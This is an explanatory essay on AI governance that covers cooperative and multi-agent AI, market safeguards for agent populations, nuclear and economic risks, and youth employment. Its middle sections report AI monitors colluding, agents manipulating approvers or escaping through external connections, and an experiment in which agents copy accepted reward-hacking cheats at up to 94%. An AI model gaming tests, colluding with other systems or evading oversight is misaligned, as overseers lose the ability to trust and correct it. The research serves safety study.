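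In the interview, Dafoe argues that alignment is not enough for a good outcome. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, great powers could still use their systems against each other, as they have used armies and nuclear threats. He also makes the stronger claim that alignment may not be strictly necessary. If researchers had solved 90% of the problem and humanity could coordinate, everyone could agree to use AI only where it was safe. That argument assumes people would know which uses are safe, and determining this is a hard part of alignment research.

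Systems can also do harm together even when their owners aren't in conflict. Dafoe's example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms set off a sell-off that erased trillions of dollars on paper before emergency measures halted trading. Each algorithm followed a rule that made sense in normal conditions. He mentions a similar accident in online bookselling, where two sellers' pricing programs drove a book's price into the millions. Suppose one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less. Neither program would look alarming on its own, but together they raise the price by about 29% each round, so a $50 book passes $1 million after 40 rounds.

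Cooperative AI, a research programme that Dafoe helped to found, aims to make AI systems better at solving such problems. He distinguishes cooperative skill from niceness. A person negotiating a contract wants an AI delegate that represents them faithfully, not one that gives things away. Cooperative skill means finding a deal that benefits both sides, communicating without revealing too much, and making promises the other side can trust. One idea is to let two AI delegates bargain in a sealed environment that releases only the final deal. Each could then disclose private information that a human negotiator would hold back for fear of the other side exploiting it.

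The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that companies would develop AI's ability to cooperate anyway because it is useful. Dafoe largely agreed, but thought early investment could bring it sooner relative to AI's other abilities. He also warned against assuming very capable systems will automatically cooperate well. Humans know roughly what other humans want, but an AI system may have unfamiliar goals, or a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour, and so give others less reason to trust it.

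Dafoe concedes two serious dangers. The first is that cooperation benefits those who take part but may harm those left out, and humans could be left out if AI systems find it easier to deal with one another than with people. Wiblin gave the example of factory farming, where human cooperation has gone very badly for animals that cannot bargain. The second danger is collusion, in which an AI system assigned to monitor another covers for it, as Enron's auditor did for Enron. Dafoe says this is probably one of the biggest downsides of the programme. Drexler, however, thinks collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

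### Governing a population of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that interacting AI systems can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars try to avoid a crash but swerve the same way. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways people do not want, for example by keeping prices high.

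Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely:

- private information
- network effects, through which small changes spread
- selection pressures that reward bad behaviour
- feedback between systems that adapt to each other
- difficulty in making credible commitments
- goals or abilities that emerge only in a group
- new security weaknesses

The flash crash is an example of feedback, and value erosion resembles selection pressure. Like Dafoe, they conclude that aligning each agent with its owner will not prevent conflict between owners whose interests diverge.

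Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might also first appear in an ecology of AI systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and credits Drexler with an earlier version. It describes a group of agents producing a financial report. One finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary. The group can do something that none of its members can do alone. A group with enough such skills might count as generally intelligent, and this might go unnoticed because developers usually test one system at a time.

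They argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software to coordinate them. Dafoe instead expects general models to prevail over specialized ones, but the two views are partly compatible because a company can turn one general model into several specialists by giving it different tools and instructions.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade services inside a controlled market with four layers of protection.

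| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit harm through the rules of interaction | Controlled links to the outside world; identities tied to legal owners; automatic halts; deposits that misbehaving agents forfeit |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for taking part | Resistance to attack; reliable shutdown; individual alignment |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect and respond to new kinds of failure | Tracking of clusters of agents whose joint ability jumps; independent human overseers |
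| Regulation | Hold people and companies accountable from outside | Liability; insurance; limits on concentrated power; international standards |

One concern is value erosion on a small scale. Safety checks take computing power and time, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more, which works only if buyers care about safety and trust the certificate.

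One argument is that many agents may be easier to govern than one powerful AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions more easily than opaque internal reasoning. But a market of agents is useful only if they can affect the outside world, and each connection to that world is also a possible escape route. Requiring human approval for important actions may also fail if agents act too quickly or learn to manipulate the human approvers. Many of the proposed safeguards do not yet exist in practice.

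### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how agents influence one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about 80% of the agents.

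Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, a label showed whether the system had accepted the code.

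| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but the jump to 94% is too large to dismiss. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. They often cited it in their written reasoning, and changing only a cheat's label changed how many agents copied it. The record also showed them a method that passed the test, which helps explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

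The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This bears on the dispute about collusion, because one copy did not cover for another in this setting. But the rejected code stayed visible, and about a third of the workers who then saw the cheat went on to cheat, so competent review was not enough to prevent cheating.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' previous work, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the label experiments because, after the start, an agent's exposure to cheating depended on what its neighbours chose to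 do.

The habit did not always last. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

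Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how models rank may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

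A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it break the rule 7% of the time and could have missed how readily it copies an accepted cheat. Part of this gap is easy to close. Many of Vaid's experiments showed a prepared record to a single agent, and any developer could add such records to ordinary tests. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading only one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Testers still need a population of agents to learn how far a cheat spreads or whether honest agents can stop it.

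In Vaid's teams, honest agents could stop much of the cheating if they spoke up early enough. After a teammate warned in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

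## The general-purpose-technology perspective: AI as a successor to steam and electricity

AI could transform a society without becoming superintelligent and without AI systems interacting much with one another. Steam power and electricity had no goals, yet they changed where people lived, what work people did and which countries could win a war. People who take the general-purpose-technology perspective expect similar changes from AI, including ordinary AI in sensors, robots and online services. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe said that, of his three perspectives, this one is closest to what most economists and policy analysts say.

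Electricity meets both parts of the definition of a general-purpose technology in Dafoe's Handbook chapter. It is a valuable input to nearly every industry, and it made complementary innovations such as refrigerators and washing machines practical. Dafoe thinks AI may be the quintessential general-purpose technology, because so many processes could use it and its potential probably exceeds human ability. He also expects its political and economic effects to arrive faster than those of most earlier general-purpose technologies.

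### What AI may share with earlier technologies

General-purpose technologies make economies grow by lowering the cost of existing processes and making new ones possible. In principle, the winners could gain enough to compensate everyone who loses. But Dafoe points out that the losers are often hard to identify in advance, so they cannot easily insure themselves or agree on compensation. The upheaval is also hard to foresee from a technology's early versions. The first printing presses were cumbersome and the first computers were very hard to program, and the upheaval came only after several generations of improvement.

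People who expect to lose from a new technology may resist it before it harms them. Workers and firms have sought political protection from new technologies, with results ranging from minor regulations to revolutions. States can also seize strategic resources or even go to war before a rival pulls ahead. They have reason to worry, because a state can hardly be a great power without mastering the mature forms of these technologies. The technologies are also dual-use, so a state that adopts them for their economic benefits acquires much of their military potential as well.

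### From ordinary AI to catastrophe

Dafoe's 2020 essay describes several ways these properties could lead to an existential catastrophe, or to conditions that make one more likely. One of these is the nuclear danger already described, in which AI could make a rival's hidden missiles and submarines easier to find by combining satellite images, undersea sensors and cyber surveillance.

A small improvement in finding weapons can greatly increase an attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation. Suppose a country hides 50 missile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 90%, about five launchers survive on average, and the probability that none survives to retaliate is only 0.5%. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99%, the probability that none survives is about 60%.

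The country with the launchers can see this too. It may give local commanders authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Either step makes a false alarm more dangerous. Its rival notices these preparations and has more reason to strike early in a crisis.

The country could also respond by building more launchers. If it had 200, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Much therefore depends on whether methods of hiding launchers improve as fast as methods of finding them, which Dafoe does not try to predict. But a government may take the same dangerous precautions if it merely believes its weapons have become vulnerable.

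AI could also lead to war by shifting power between states. Dafoe mentions the commitment problem, which a simple example can illustrate. Two states dispute a territory worth 100 this decade and 100 in the next. Today the declining state would win a war with 70% probability, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. Once its rival has adopted AI, its chance of winning falls to 30%. A war in the second decade would then be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to it, so the rival need not offer it more than 20. Even if the rival gives up the whole territory in the first decade, peace is worth only 100 + 20 = 120 to the declining state. Both sides would do better if the rival promised 35 in the second decade, but nobody can enforce that promise, so the declining state attacks.

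AI could also concentrate wealth, displace workers, and make surveillance and repression cheaper. Dafoe fears that, in the extreme, this could lead to a global totalitarian regime that nobody could remove, locking in its rulers' values. Milder outcomes could still leave governments less competent to handle other dangers.

Finally, AI could weaken public deliberation. Dafoe thought social media had arguably already made political communities more polarised and less able to agree on facts. He also worried about mass manipulation based on psychological profiles, though he did not think this was possible in 2020. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, mass manipulation is less likely,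 but AI could still damage public debate by producing ordinary propaganda very cheaply.

### The information lens

Information technologies, which are roughly a special case of general-purpose technologies, have some economic properties of their own. Firms pay high fixed costs to create an information product, but low marginal costs to supply one more customer because information is cheap to copy. Dafoe gives the example of a navigation service, which is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to offer to another driver. Training a new AI model likewise costs far more than running one copy of it.

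*Illustration with invented figures: two firms each spend $1 billion a year on developing a model.*

| Customers | Development cost per customer | Cost of serving a customer | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 100 million | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The larger firm can charge $30 and earn $1 billion a year in profit, while the smaller one would lose $80 on every customer at that price. Network effects also favor larger firms, because a service such as messaging becomes more useful as more people join. Information technology also lets a few star performers or designers serve a whole market and take most of its income.

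Yet the same low marginal costs can make consumption more equal. A billionaire watches largely the same films and uses largely the same navigation apps and social networks as someone on a median wage. Dafoe cites research to suggest that free digital services may be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each smartphone user. Incomes could therefore diverge while consumption becomes more similar, at least for digital goods. The argument is weaker for AI than for films, because an AI model uses computing power every time it works on a problem, and richer customers can buy more computing power.

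Information is also hard to keep from competitors. Dafoe notes that they can sometimes catch up much faster just from learning that something is possible. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, write that rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. A few firms may therefore dominate the market at any given time without being secure in their lead.

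Better information also changes who can control whom. The telegraph and radio greatly reduced the independence of ambassadors and ships' captains, because their superiors could reach them. Dafoe expects autonomous weapons to give commanders similar control, by ending their dependence on officers who might refuse to shoot civilians. Some inventions, including the printing press and modern encryption, have had the opposite effect. He thinks it is too early to say whether AI will strengthen the state overall. But where a government and its citizens are already in an uneasy balance, he expects AI to favour the government, because sensors will record more behaviour and algorithms will open more decisions to political control.

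### Finding an institution that fits

The broad collaboration that Dafoe recommended would include economists, security scholars and existing agencies, whose fields overlap. In the 2020 essay, he observes that competition policy for AI and rivalry between great powers affect each other, so an expert in one needs some understanding of the other. In the chapter, he recommends "scalable governance", meaning solving present problems in ways that will also help with more extreme ones later.

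To decide who should govern a particular use of AI, Dafoe first asks what externalities it creates, and then whether any institution is equipped to manage them. His main example is the self-driving car. Its most important externality is the effect of driving software on other road users, and traffic-safety agencies are the obvious candidates to regulate it because they already deal with human drivers. Applied in more detail, the test looks roughly like this:

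| What an institution needs | In the case of self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Authority over the places affected | Control of national roads, and a way to harmonise rules across borders |
| Authority over the issues | Existing safety powers, extended to hacking, privacy and crash data |
| Legitimacy | Fair representation of road users, travellers and carmakers |
| Technical competence | Ability to judge software from simulations and the crash records of whole fleets |
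| Institutional competence | Ability to divide liability between makers and users |
| Influence | Penalties or other incentives strong enough to change what companies do |

An agency that is good at inspecting brakes may fail several of these requirements at first, but it can hire engineers and ask for new powers. Dafoe warns that public attention may go to the wrong issue. People are fascinated by the question of whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash, but he considers it largely irrelevant to improving their lives.

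The self-driving car industry's record gives some support for adapting existing institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, with its more aggressive competitor Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind. They believe safety helped Waymo succeed. However, only a handful of companies have tried to deploy self-driving cars, and regulators could learn from crashes because they are visible and happen one at a time. Regulators trying to prevent a nuclear crisis don't have frequent small crises to learn from.

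The test is hardest to meet when people disagree about what an institution should achieve. Dafoe discusses software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that one such system wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Even a careful programmer may be unable to remove every such difference.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. An algorithm flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of its flags are right and it catches 80% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, the groups will differ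 on at least one of these three measures. Somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable, and they can't settle that through technical competence.

A dispute over AI can also become a proxy for a larger political fight. Dafoe's example is social media moderation, where American conservatives and liberals distrust each other's aims so much that both may reject a regulator as illegitimate. The problem is worse between great powers, because no government above them can enforce a decision. Self-driving cars come close to passing the test, but the nuclear path would need a global institution that does not exist.

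### Is a normal technology a safe one?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the comparison with electricity but draw a much calmer conclusion from it. They call AI a "normal" technology, though they agree that normal technologies can transform societies. They mainly argue that after a method is invented, companies still have to build products, people have to change their habits, and organisations have to rearrange their work. These changes took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies.

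Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In early 2026, Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. This is still far from the reorganization that factories needed to benefit much from electricity.

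If AI spreads this slowly, societies have time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for drastic policy. They favour building resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2026 essay, they recommend paying experts to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. These measures help regardless of where an attack comes from. Restrictions on AI models fail if one capable model becomes freely available, and enforcing them could require governments to control what researchers publish.

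They admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the US government is bad at this. They also admit that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. Their case against restrictions therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. The history of computer security has some encouraging examples, but they expect a rough transition and think poorly defended institutions are at risk.

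The AI Futures Project makes a more fundamental objection. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overturn arguments about what it cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that the speed of research matters little, because benefits and harms come mostly from using AI. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic therefore does not refute them. But their reply depends on people and institutions continuing to control how fast AI is adopted. They predict this partly because they doubt that AI can become much more capable than people assisted by AI.

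Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This leaves out much of what worries Dafoe. Hospitals may take decades to adopt a new diagnostic system, but a navy that can suddenly find enemy submarines has a strong reason to use that ability at once. Their argument about slow diffusion is therefore a better answer to his fears about jobs than to his fears about war.

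Dafoe uses a historical parallel to argue for taking such fears seriously even when the details are uncertain. In the late 1920s, some military analysts expected unstoppable bombers to drop poison gas on cities. They were wrong about the timing and the weapon, but they foresaw the strategic logic of the nuclear age. The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a government that acted on the forecast's details would have prepared for the wrong weapon.

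The two sides also disagree about work. In his reply to optimists about competition, Dafoe argues that workers gained from industrialisation because machines made their labour more valuable, and that AI may not do the same. Economists distinguish between technologies that substitute for labour and those that complement it, though one technology can do both. Calculating machines replaced the people whose job was to do sums, but made other mathematical skills more valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them, so human labour would still be needed even if AI took over every task people do today.

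### Jobs for young workers

Employment data from 2026 provide an early test of whether AI is replacing labour. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records from the company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform, then compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

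Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

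Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to distinguish substitution from complementary use. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to the model. Where people used it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is the study's best evidence that AI is substituting for beginners. One possible reason is that AI is better at the written knowledge people learn in formal education than at what they learn through practice.

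The study does not establish that AI caused the decline. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be affecting the work that graduates do. Exposed and unexposed jobs were also already on somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, the three economists caution against treating any single study as definitive.

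The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. They examined more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the decline as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people.

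But Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations had also fallen, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Young people can therefore find it harder to enter an occupation while the number of people working in it hardly changes. The finding about total employment does not rule out substitution, since a firm could hire fewer beginners and keep more of its experienced staff.

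Canadian evidence gives more reason for doubt. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. It also found that total employment rose between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of occupations' possible exposure to AI, but growth was generally weaker for younger workers. A general slowdown in hiring could hold young people back even if AI had no effect, because a firm that stops recruiting hurts people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. This explanation fits the American figures less well, since young people's employment there grew in less exposed occupations.

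Together, the American and French studies make it plausible that AI is replacing some young workers' labour, but they don't establish how much. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) similarly concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms' adoption is modest and too little time has passed. Dafoe's larger fear is that human labour as a whole will lose its value. The growing employment of experienced Americans is evidence that this has not yet begun. But experienced workers start as beginners, so if firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced workers and have a stronger reason to automate that work too.
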